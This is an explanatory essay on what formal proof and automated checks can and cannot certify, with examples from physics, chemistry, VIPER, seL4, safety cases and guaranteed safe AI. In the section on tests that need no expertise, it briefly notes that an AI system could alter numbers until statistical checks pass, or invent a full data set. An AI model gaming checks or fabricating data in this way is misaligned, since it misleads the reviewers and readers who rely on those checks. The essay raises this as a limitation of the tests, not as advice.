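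But Lean treats the symbols in this proof only as real numbers. The theory assumes that all sites are equivalent, so the assumed rates would be wrong for a surface where some sites hold molecules more tightly than others. The proof would still be valid, and only a chemist or an experiment could show that it doesn't apply to that surface.

### An error in particle physics

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a kind of field that gives other particles their mass. A popular extension has two. The extended model makes sense only if its potential, the energy for each value of the fields, never falls below some fixed number. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) gave a test for this condition that became a standard reference.

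Twenty years later, Tooby-Smith (2026) reported in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* that the test was wrong. He had chosen the earlier paper for Physlib, a library of physics in Lean, because he expected it to be easy to formalise and unlikely to contain an error.

The potential has the form

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k)

where K₀ is the overall size of the fields and k is a vector, of length at most 1, that gives a direction. The functions J₂ and J₄ depend on the model's parameters. The 2006 paper claimed that V has a floor exactly when every direction meets one of two conditions: J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. These conditions do guarantee a floor in each direction separately. But the floors can get lower and lower from one direction to the next, so that no single floor works for all of them.

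In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is 0 and the counterexample passes the test. In the direction k₁ = cos s, k₂ = −sin s, for a small angle s, J₂ is about −s and J₄ is about s⁴/4. The lowest value of V in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), or about −1/s². This is roughly −100 when s is 0.1 and −10,000 when s is 0.01, so the potential has no lower bound.

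Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith. In the borderline case, they now also require a single constant C for which J₂² ≤ C × J₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive. The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith does not expect it to change much of the later work. As far as he knows, it is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper to be found through formalisation.

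He worries about how many other papers would fail, since this was one of the first that anyone tried to formalise. So few attempts can't establish an error rate, but there is a little more evidence from economics and computation, where *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise papers, has found no fatal mistake so far. It has found minor errors, unstated assumptions and incorrect proofs of true theorems, and an AI agent found new proofs for those theorems.

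The Lean formalization also assumed the two-doublet model. Maniatis and colleagues analysed the potential without quantum corrections and said that a more detailed study should include them. Experiments would have to determine whether a second Higgs doublet exists.

### When the assumptions contain the conclusion

Someone can make almost any scientific theorem easy to prove by assuming too much. *AxQM* (2026), a set of formal problems from quantum mechanics, describes two ways this happens. An author may write the conclusion into a definition, or move the conclusion or a critical step into the assumptions. An engineer who assumed that no joint in a bridge will crack within fifty years could give a flawless proof that the joints will last fifty years. *AxQM* identifies such errors in published quantum information benchmarks whose code Lean had accepted.

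Formal checks are especially likely to miss errors in physics because its textbooks often use the same words for a physical object and the mathematical object that represents it. A proof assistant can't check that the two correspond, even in principle. This problem is separate from faithful translation, since a formal statement may match the text exactly and still describe the wrong system.

Sorting assumptions by type makes them easier to review. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) formalises the Seiberg–Witten solution, a well-known result in quantum field theory. It separates physical postulates from mathematical axioms, which are established theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean for this project. Mathematicians can replace the axioms with proofs over time, and physicists can go straight to the postulates.

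Writing formal statements and proofs has become cheap. *FormalScience* (2026) reports that one physicist, with help from AI models, formalized 200 physics statements and their proofs within a month for about $50.

### Letting an AI system propose the assumptions

In November 2026 the chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov tested a procedure in which an AI agent writes both the assumptions and the proof (*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, 2026). They gave the agent a question in ordinary language. It built a mathematical model, searched the literature or asked for more information, and revised its proof until the proof checker Lean accepted it. Software then extracted the assumptions, definitions and conclusions, and a human researcher read them as Lean code. If the researcher rejected anything, the agent had to revise its work.

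They ran four tasks with two agents, which worked separately.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Lines a person read (Claude; GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next ball from a box is black | 81.5% | 81.5% | 23 of 363; 24 of 289 |
| Number of fish in a simulated lake | 5,870–5,880 on average, in the main scenario | About 3,388 on average | 97 of 428; 39 of 207 |
| When to salt water so that it boils soonest | Adding it at once is no slower | Adding it at once is no slower | 41 of 329; 27 of 273 |
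| Time for coffee to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C | About 22 minutes | 30–32 minutes | 25 of 115; 16 of 273 |

Medvedev and colleagues report that both agents answered all four questions correctly. But the two agents' answers about fish and coffee differ a good deal. The paper's expected answer for the fish question is a set of probability distributions, not a particular number, so very different totals could both count as correct.

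The coffee answers differ because the agents made different assumptions about the cup. Both assumed a room at 20 °C and derived the same formula, (C/G) × ln(7/4), where C is the heat needed to warm the cup and coffee by one degree and G is how fast they lose heat per degree above room temperature. Claude ignored the heat stored in the mug, while GPT included it and made its own assumptions about heat loss. Nobody had measured a real cup, and neither proof contained an error that Lean could detect.

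In the fish task, Claude's estimate ranged from about 2,800 to 17,000 depending on one assumption about how easily an observer could detect the fish.

Even the agents' agreement on the ball problem depended on an assumption they shared. In the problem, a person has drawn ten balls, all black, from a box of 50. In similar boxes, 75% of the balls are black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both agents assumed that the share of black balls follows a smooth distribution called the beta-binomial. Suppose instead that about 80% of the boxes hold 40 black balls and the rest hold 27 or 28. The mean and standard deviation are the same, yet the chance that the next ball is black is about 75%. The human reviewer has to decide which kind of distribution is reasonable, because the mean and standard deviation do not determine it.

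The eight runs took 27 rounds of human review in total, and only one run needed just one round. Claude's work on the fish gave the most trouble, taking 43 Lean checks and six human reviews, and the machine crashed once when it ran out of memory. GPT's figure of 3,388 came from ordinary numerical computation that Lean had not certified.

The human reader had far fewer lines to check than Lean did, but those lines required knowledge of both Lean and the subject. Medvedev and colleagues accept this and say that future researchers will need solid knowledge of the world to judge what machines assume. Their experiment shows that the procedure can produce finished proofs, but it does not measure how often a reviewer approves a bad assumption, because they did not plant any.

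### How much of a paper's risk lies in the derivation?

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the risk of error in a typical scientific paper comes from the derivation, the data or the choice of model. The shares must vary by field, since a paper in theoretical physics may be nearly all derivation and a drug trial contains very little.

In 2014 Arturo Casadevall, Grant Steen and Ferric Fang studied 423 biomedical papers retracted for honest error. They traced more than half to laboratory mistakes, such as contaminated samples, and about a fifth to mistakes in analysis. Retractions cover only errors that someone noticed and thought serious, so these shares may not hold for papers in general.

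The choice of model can matter even when nobody makes a mistake. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates for darker-skinned players ran from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds. The disagreement came from choices such as which other features of the players to take into account, so a proof assistant could have confirmed every team's calculations without reducing it.

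### Tests that need no knowledge of the subject

Anyone can find some errors in data and calculation without subject expertise, for example by checking units. A formula that adds a length to a time must be wrong, whatever it describes. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, which are about 4.45 times smaller.

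John-Paul Ore, Carrick Detweiler and Sebastian Elbaum automated this check for robot software in 2017. Their tool found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 systems, and 87% of its high-confidence warnings were correct. But a unit check misses any error that leaves the units unchanged, such as the S in place of S₀ in the Langmuir manuscript, because both are concentrations.

Statcheck, a program that Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote for psychology papers, tests whether reported statistics agree with one another. A paper might report t(28) = 1.90, p < 0.05. The first two numbers determine the third, and here p is about 0.07, so the result is not significant by the usual standard. In 2016 Nuijten and colleagues published a check of more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that reported such tests had at least one inconsistency, and one in eight had an error that may have changed a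 conclusion.

In a later comparison with checks by hand, statcheck caught between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies, depending on its settings, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of consistent results. At the worst of these rates, about 30% of its flags would be wrong if one result in ten were inconsistent. Statcheck also reads only results in a standard format, so it misses many that appear in tables.

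The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016, needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number answer, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so the reported mean is impossible.

The test catches a smaller share of wrong means as the sample grows. With 28 people, a mean can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings, so the test would catch about 72% of wrong means if their last two digits were random. It would catch half with 50 people and none with 100 or more.

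Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology papers, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. This suggests that false alarms are uncommon, but nine is a small sample, and the researchers who shared data may not be typical. An impossible mean can also have an innocent cause, such as one person skipping a question.

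None of these tests can show that a paper is right. They also work best on careless authors. An AI system can run the tests on its own draft and change the numbers until they pass, or invent a complete data set and compute the mean from it.

### AutoVerifier

Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, make a much larger claim. They say that their system can verify technical claims in any emerging field for analysts who have no expertise in it. It uses a language model to work through six steps:

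1. Collect papers, patents and other documents on the topic.
2. Break each document into short claims with a subject, a relation and an object, and label the kind of evidence behind each claim.
3. Compare a document's claims with its own evidence.
4. Compare them with other sources, and look for the causes of any disagreement.
5. Search for financial interests and business ties.
6. Combine the results into a verdict, with a level of confidence.

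Analysts who knew nothing about quantum computing tested AutoVerifier on a May 2025 paper from Kipu Quantum, a company that sells quantum software. The paper claimed that the company's algorithm, running on an IBM quantum processor, solved certain optimisation problems faster than ordinary computers. AutoVerifier extracted 20 claims from the paper and rated 6 as fully supported, 8 as partly supported, 3 as overstated and 3 as neutral. It concluded that the algorithm does run on real hardware but that the speed advantage is probably not genuine.

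Some of its findings needed little knowledge of physics. The abstract predicted an advantage of "several orders of magnitude", but the body of the paper contained no analysis to support this. The speedup of "up to a factor of 80" came from a single extreme case, and typical speedups were between 5 and 7. A careful, patient reader could find such mismatches in any field, and a system that finds them quickly would be useful.

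The decisive evidence came from experts who had already examined the claim. Researchers at D-Wave, a competitor, had replaced the quantum step with a simple classical one and obtained comparable solutions. Another group had found that the advantage disappeared when they timed the whole process. In March 2026, Kipu's own researchers acknowledged, in a benchmark with an IBM scientist, that classical solvers "reach or surpass" their method. AutoVerifier gathered these results well, but no one has shown that it could have reached the same verdict in May 2025, before they were published.

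One case cannot support the claim that the system "can reliably evaluate" new technologies. Du and colleagues chose a paper they knew was contested. A system that called every paper overstated would also have passed. They report no error rates and no trial on a sound paper that attracted unfair criticism. A fair test would use many papers, some right and some wrong, and give the system only the documents available before experts had agreed on which were right.

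AutoVerifier's method depends more on the field than the paper suggests. Its scale of evidence ranks computer simulations above mathematical proofs, which may make sense for quantum hardware but is the wrong order for a mathematics paper. Someone also still has to check its reasoning. AutoVerifier reports that the quantum timings left out about 2 seconds of preparation, and says that including it would "roughly double" running times of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds. That is right for the longest runs, but the shortest would take eleven times as long.

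### How fields compare

Ding and colleagues rank verification signals in eight tiers. Formal verifiers are in tier I, and the bottom tiers, VI to VIII, include human judgment and a model's own opinion. The table applies these tiers to kinds of work from this section and earlier ones.

| Kind of work | Main signal | Tier | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics with a formal proof | Proof assistant | I | Whether the statement is the intended one |
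| Search for better algorithms | Running the program | II–III | Cases that nobody tested |
| Laboratory chemistry and materials | Physical experiment | II–III | Whether researchers identified the product correctly |
| Automated data analysis | Often the system's own assessment | VI–VIII | Most of the argument |

AI systems can be poor judges of their own work. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, an AI chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that ran a full research loop without human help, seven only repeated runs mechanically. Only one, built before language-model agents existed, had an outside check of its results within the loop.

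Each tier in the ranking describes how firmly a signal settles the question it addresses, not how far to trust a whole argument, since most scientific arguments raise several questions. The algebra in Langmuir's theory has a tier I check, but testing whether the theory fits a particular surface requires an experiment, and assessing the experiment's design requires human judgment.

A legal example shows how little a mechanical check can cover. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had an AI system map the arguments in 164 pages of briefs from a US Supreme Court case about disabled people's access to hotel websites. The map had 40 arguments, 52 attacks of one argument on another and 40 links of support. The AI system then wrote a program to check the map, which confirmed that every link joined two arguments on the map. The program also printed a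 message that the order of the arguments fitted the dates of the briefs, but the code printed in the paper never tests this and would print the same message for any map. The program does not test whether an attack succeeds in law, and the AI system told the user that an expert would have to check the map's legal accuracy.

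## Can a formal argument certify an engineered system?

Engineers use a description of a part to calculate how it will behave before anyone makes it. A proof assistant can check the calculation, but the finished part may not match the description.

Suppose a steel beam 2 m long sticks out from a wall, with one end fixed and the other free. Engineers call this a cantilever. A load of 1,000 N, roughly the weight of a heavy adult, hangs from the free end, which must not drop more than 3 mm. The standard formula for the drop is

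PL³/(3EI)

P is the load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material, and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For this beam, I is 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴. Steel has an E of about 200 GPa, so the end drops about 1.7 mm and the beam passes.

If the supplier sends aluminium by mistake, E is only about 70 GPa and the end drops about 4.8 mm. The derivation is still valid for a beam with an E of 200 GPa, but its conclusion is false for the beam on the wall.

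A beam of genuine steel can also exceed the limit, because the formula assumes that the wall holds the beam rigidly. If the fixing turns by a thousandth of a radian (less than 0.06 of a degree), the free end drops another 2 mm and exceeds the limit. The formula also ignores the beam's own weight, which adds about 0.2 mm if the beam weighs 16 kg per metre. A structural engineer would ask about the fixing straight away, but a reader without that expertise would see nothing in the algebra to suggest the question.

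An engineer can make the argument safer by assuming less. Under the formula's other assumptions, the beam meets the 3 mm limit whenever E is at least 112 GPa. A proof that assumes only this minimum for E covers every ordinary steel, so the inspector doesn't need an exact figure but still has to examine the beam to rule out less stiff metals.

### Fetzer's objection to program proofs

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proofs about computer programs face the same problem. People can prove things about an algorithm, such as a method of sorting a list, from its definition because it is an abstract object. But a program running on a machine causes physical events, and people can learn how a physical machine behaves only through experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's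 performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

He was attacking claims like the one Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, made in 1969, that people could in principle use a program's text to deduce all the consequences of running it. The logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's claim in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), a review of the dispute. A reader pointed out that the quotation omitted Hoare's qualification "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase was ambiguous, since computer scientists use "environment" both for a machine's actual surroundings and for a mathematical object representing them.

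Some of Fetzer's critics merely called his article ill-informed and dangerous. Bevier, Smith and Young gave a better answer, arguing that if engineers describe a computer down to its logic gates, the only remaining gap is between each physical gate and the simple function it should compute. They thought this gap too small to matter, and said that anyone who denied that a gate and its function were related would also have to deny that physics can use mathematics. They saw verification as a science that makes accurate predictions and did not claim mathematical certainty for it. Dobson and Randell thought that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had misread what a proof was for. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

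None of these replies defends a guarantee about a physical machine, so Fetzer won that point. But his argument applies equally to the cantilever formula, which engineers are right to use. It counts against verification only if verification is supposed to give certainty, and Fetzer accepted a summary of his position that made this explicit. He answered his critics at greater length in *Philosophical Aspects of Program Verification* (1991).

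Barwise treated program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. He thought computers were easier to model than most things because people had designed them. He was more worried about the setting in which a program is used. A program may carry out its algorithm perfectly even though the algorithm is wrong for the job. To rule this out, someone would need a model of the setting and the users, including what the users believe and how well they handle a mouse. Barwise wrote that many bugs in released programs come from situations the designers did not foresee.

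### The VIPER microprocessor

VIPER was a microprocessor that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory, designed in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. A 1988 advertisement claimed that it was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip met it. NASA commissioned a review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, in which Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that nobody had formally verified the design.

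RSRE had described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level stated what each instruction does, and the lowest listed the logic gates. A complete proof would have connected the two. RSRE hired Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to produce machine-checked proofs for the upper levels. Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* described a proof that the top two levels agree, but the rest of the proof, down to the gates, was incomplete.

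| Connection | What people had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to the main stages of executing an instruction | Cohn completed a proof of more than a million steps | Any proof linking these stages to the levels below |
| Top level to the block design (registers, arithmetic unit and so on) | Cohn worked out what the design does for each kind of instruction, and the designers looked the results over | A proof that these results match the top level |
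| Block design to logic gates | RSRE simulated the circuits with over 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and a proof for the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit, which RSRE had tested as eight 4-bit slices |

RSRE had also translated the block design by hand between two languages that had no formal connection. The top-level specification left out resets and memory timeouts, both of which matter for safety. It also didn't define signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that VIPER's addition instruction correctly adds two integers that may be negative.

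The machine-checked part was still useful. An RSRE scientist had already proved by hand that the top two levels agreed, but Cohn found errors in the second level that the hand proof had missed. For example, VIPER was supposed to check whether each new instruction was legal, but the second-level description checked the previous instruction instead. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had written that description only for the proof.

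John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote the foreword to Brock and Hunt's report. He accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct, but said that informal argument, simulation and tests on real chips made him confident in the design. In 1989 RSRE had also repeated the gate-level check on a newer version with a better tool, which confirmed everything except some comparators that were too large for it to check.

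Fetzer's argument explains little of what went wrong with VIPER's proof. Most of the gaps were between one abstract description and another, where a proof was possible but unfinished. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn credits the designers with intending from the start that VIPER be formally verified. The problem was that sellers advertised the verification as already achieved.

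Customers took the claim seriously. Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in a A$12 million railway signalling project, threatened legal action for misrepresentation after it learned of the critical reports, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) circulated in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Cohn had warned in 1988 that treating such claims as assurances against design failure "could have catastrophic results". The Ministry of Defence replied that the matter depended on how one interpreted the words, and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed.

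MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as reflecting a basic disagreement about what "proof" means. Some people reserved the word for a derivation in which every step follows a formal rule. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that by that definition most of mathematics would be unproven. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER under licence, sued the Ministry, but the company went into liquidation before a court could hear the case.

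### What verified software has achieved

seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the C language, are among the best-known successes of verification since VIPER. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who has worked on both proof and testing, gives their sizes. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. CompCert has 42,000 lines in total, of which about 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 the proof. Adding one feature to seL4 later meant about a person-year of re-verification, the kind of cost that De Millo and colleagues had predicted.

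In 2009, the seL4 team published a list of what its proof relied on: the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code. Later work removed the compiler from the list for some processors. VIPER's customers never had such a list. seL4's list was useful in 2018, when researchers revealed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secrets from processors by measuring how long operations take. Users of seL4 could see that its proofs did not cover timing.

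The best evidence that these proofs work comes from fuzzing, which means trying to break software by running it on enormous numbers of random inputs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. They found none in the optimisation stages that CompCert's proof covers, though they found some in its unverified parts.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, together with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The blog's author removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and told it to look for faults. After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere:

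- **The archive reader.** A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data. The reader believed it and ran out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program.
- **Lean's runtime.** This is the ordinary C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. To store n bytes it reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. But a 64-bit computer's counter returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program could then write past the end.

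Every Lean program that used this kind of storage relied on the faulty code. The kernel can also fail. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a July fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem.

Errors in verified systems often occur where verified code meets unverified code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers, and found 16 bugs. None was in the coordination protocols, which the proofs covered. Most were at the interface with unverified code that did not behave as the proofs assumed.

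Hardware verifiers now tend to claim less than VIPER's sellers did. Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, describes machine-checked proofs about the architecture of Morello, an experimental Arm processor. The architecture is the set of rules that every conforming chip must follow, so a flaw in the rules would affect every such chip. The proofs can rule out certain security flaws in the rules, but they do not show that a manufactured chip follows the rules.

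### Testing a specification

Because a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in a specification, Donaldson recommends testing specifications as people test programs. One way is to write an obviously wrong program and see whether the specification rejects it. For example, a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. On its own, lean-zip's theorem about recovering the original file has a similar weakness, since a program that copied the file without compressing it would satisfy it.

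Testers can also compare a specification with other accounts of the same system. Donaldson's group did this for SPIR-V, a language that graphics processors use. SPIR-V's rules for loops and branches were so complicated that they did not always have the effect their designers intended. The group wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, the test suites, a checking program and the opinions of engineers. Whenever two of these disagreed, at least one was wrong. The comparison led to simpler rules, which are now in the official specification.

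The model could explore only small programs. Donaldson relies on the "small scope hypothesis", the idea that most mistakes in a specification appear in some small example. In this project and a related one, the problems appeared in small examples, and the group found no more in larger ones. But this does not prove that larger programs have no further problems.

Some tests work even when nobody knows the correct answer. Donaldson's group found graphics bugs by rewriting a program in ways that should not change its picture, then checking whether the picture changed. A tester could check a program that calculates the cantilever's drop by doubling the load, which should double the drop, or doubling the length, which should multiply the drop by eight. These tests could expose a mistake in the formula, but they would pass whether the program used the stiffness of steel or aluminium, so they would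 not reveal that the supplier had sent the wrong metal.

### Safety cases

A proof about software is usually only part of the argument for using a system. A safety case sets out the whole argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Railways, air traffic control and the armed forces also use them.

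Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it.

| Element | Shape | Example for the cantilever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, a claim to establish | Rectangle | The free end drops no more than 3 mm |
| Strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to smaller claims | Parallelogram | Calculate the drop from the beam formula |
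| Solution, a piece of evidence | Circle | A stiffness test on the delivered beam |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Indoor use with a load of up to 1,000 N |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The wall fixing does not turn |

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument, much like Toulmin's conditions of rebuttal. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University distinguished doubts about a claim, about its evidence, and about the step from the evidence to the claim. If someone measures a drop of 5 mm, the claim is in doubt. If the stiffness test used a different beam, the evidence is in doubt. A loose wall fixing casts doubt on the step from a stiff beam to a small drop. Reviewers can record such doubts in a diagram, but they have to think of them first.

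### Can logic find the errors in a safety case?

William Greenwell and colleagues (2006) collected types of faulty reasoning from general lists of fallacies and from three real safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss nuclear waste repository. Their taxonomy has 33 fallacies in eight groups, including circular reasoning, misuse of language, mathematical errors and the omission of key evidence.

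Software could find some of these without knowing the subject. For example, a program can detect that claim A depends on claim B while B depends on A. It is harder to catch two teams using "tested" in different senses, one meaning that a part passed and the other that someone ran the test. If both write it as the same symbol, a formal checker will treat the two meanings as one. Missing evidence is harder still to catch, as with corrosion in the bridge report.

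Patrick Graydon asked in 2015 whether writing safety arguments in formal logic solves a real problem. He surveyed the proposals for doing so and found little evidence that formal logic improved the arguments. It could make them worse, because fewer engineers would be able to read them. He called for experiments to settle the question. Two years later, he and Michael Holloway examined methods for calculating numerical confidence in a safety argument. Proponents had usually tested these methods on a single example, and Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases.

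The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows how badly a safety case can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. In his 2009 review, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

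BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, a problem that someone who knew nothing about aircraft could have found by counting. But only someone who knew the Nimrod could have judged the danger of a hot pipe near a possible fuel leak. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that people could understand, and a longer formal argument might have made the Nimrod's even longer and harder to understand.

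John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield think logic can still help if safety arguments separate reasoning from evidence. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims must strictly imply the larger ones. If they don't, the author has to state the missing assumption as another claim. Software can then check the structure, while people judge whether the evidence supports the lowest-level claims and look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

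A formal argument makes it easier to add up doubts about its premises. If the argument is valid, the probability that its conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. For example, if each of ten premises has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being false. This limit holds even if the errors are related. But it becomes useless for long arguments, since with 100 such premises it reaches 100%.

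Rushby and Bloomfield also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its alternatives. Suppose that 99% of the steel beams in a warehouse are labelled "steel", but so are 20% of the aluminium beams. Finding the label on a beam then multiplies the odds that it is steel by about five. If a magnet sticks to 95% of the steel beams and only 1% of the aluminium ones, finding that it sticks to a beam multiplies the odds by 95. A checker can do this arithmetic, but the figures must come from someone who knows the warehouse.

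The strict structure of a formal argument makes it clear what a reviewer has to accept, but some claims are still hard to judge. For example, a safety case might need the premise "we have identified every serious hazard". The conclusion then follows logically, but the hardest part of the assessment is deciding whether that premise is true.

### Language models and safety arguments

Language models could help write and check these diagrams. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) had a group of AI agents write a risk assessment. Other models divided the text into claims and labelled pairs of claims as supporting, attacking or unrelated. The system can also flag any claim that contradicts a list of facts the user supplies.

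Cakar and Kristensson report a score of 94.4 out of 100 for finding claims and 0.81 out of 1 for labelling how they relate. Both scores fall when the system misses items or adds false ones. But the first comes from student essays and the second from about 290 short texts, so neither measures accuracy on a real safety case. The system's comparison of claims with facts also depends on its list of facts being correct. If the list wrongly gives the cantilever's material as steel, the system will flag a correct claim that it is aluminium.

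In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues asked language models to suggest defeaters for a system that protects a particle collider's machinery and for a small-drone system. The models found some defeaters that experts had already listed and some plausible new ones. Such suggestions can help an engineer who can judge them. The models are now old, and two systems are too few to show how often a model would miss a serious hazard.

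### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed applying formal proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which people can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

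For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model might cover demand, weather and the behaviour of power lines. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. The system could be too complicated for anyone to understand, but its operators would use only actions that it had a valid proof for. The proposal ranks world models by how much people can trust them, and the most ambitious would have a proven connection to fundamental physics.

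Andrew Dickson set out the main objections later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof about the physical world can at best cover a rough approximation of it over a short period. Many of the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubted that AI would overcome these problems in time to help.

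Dalrymple and his colleagues had already accepted part of this. Their guarantees are relative to the world model, and a guarantee may only limit the probability that something goes wrong. A model can also use cautious ranges where exact values are unknown. Grid operators could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler controller if the two diverge. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the co-authors, had separately proposed hardware that would erase its secret keys if it detected tampering.

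Cautious ranges work well for imprecise measurements. For the cantilever, a proof could allow any load up to 1,200 N and any stiffness from 190 to 210 GPa, and the drop would still be at most about 2.1 mm. Ranges help less when the model leaves out a cause, such as a wall fixing that turns. Engineers have seen enough loose fixings to include one in the next model, but nobody has comparable experience of how a person's body or a society would respond to something designed by a very capable AI system. Monitoring helps only if the first sign of trouble appears before the harm. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for biology than for electricity grids, where engineers already have models they test every day.

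Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Its early plans included applications such as energy networks. In May 2026 the programme asked for proposals on cybersecurity, where the model must mostly describe other software. According to Donaldson, teams are to use AI to build security-critical components good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their most important properties.

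Donaldson's own project under this call, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. He chose it partly because the specification is unusually clear. A model's next word is a mathematical function of its weights and the text so far, and the software must compute that function correctly despite the shortcuts that make it fast. He also hopes to rule out failures that would expose one customer's data to another. The project has only recently begun. If it succeeds, its proofs will show that the software runs a model faithfully, even if that model gives dangerous advice.

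## How reliably do AI reviewers find errors in long arguments?

An AI reviewer can check a safety case, a physics paper or an informal proof in its original form, but its approval deserves only as much trust as its record of finding errors justifies.

### Ways to use a model as a reviewer

The simplest way to review an argument with an AI model is to give it the whole argument and ask whether the argument is correct. In step-level grading, the model marks each step right or wrong, and the argument passes only if every step is marked right. A model can also write a critique, a list of alleged errors with reasons, for a person or another model to assess. Because a model's answers vary between runs, users often repeat the review and combine the results.

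Grading each step of a solution became popular because faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Recchia and colleagues report that training on such judgements worked much better than training on final answers alone.

### Training a reviewer together with an author

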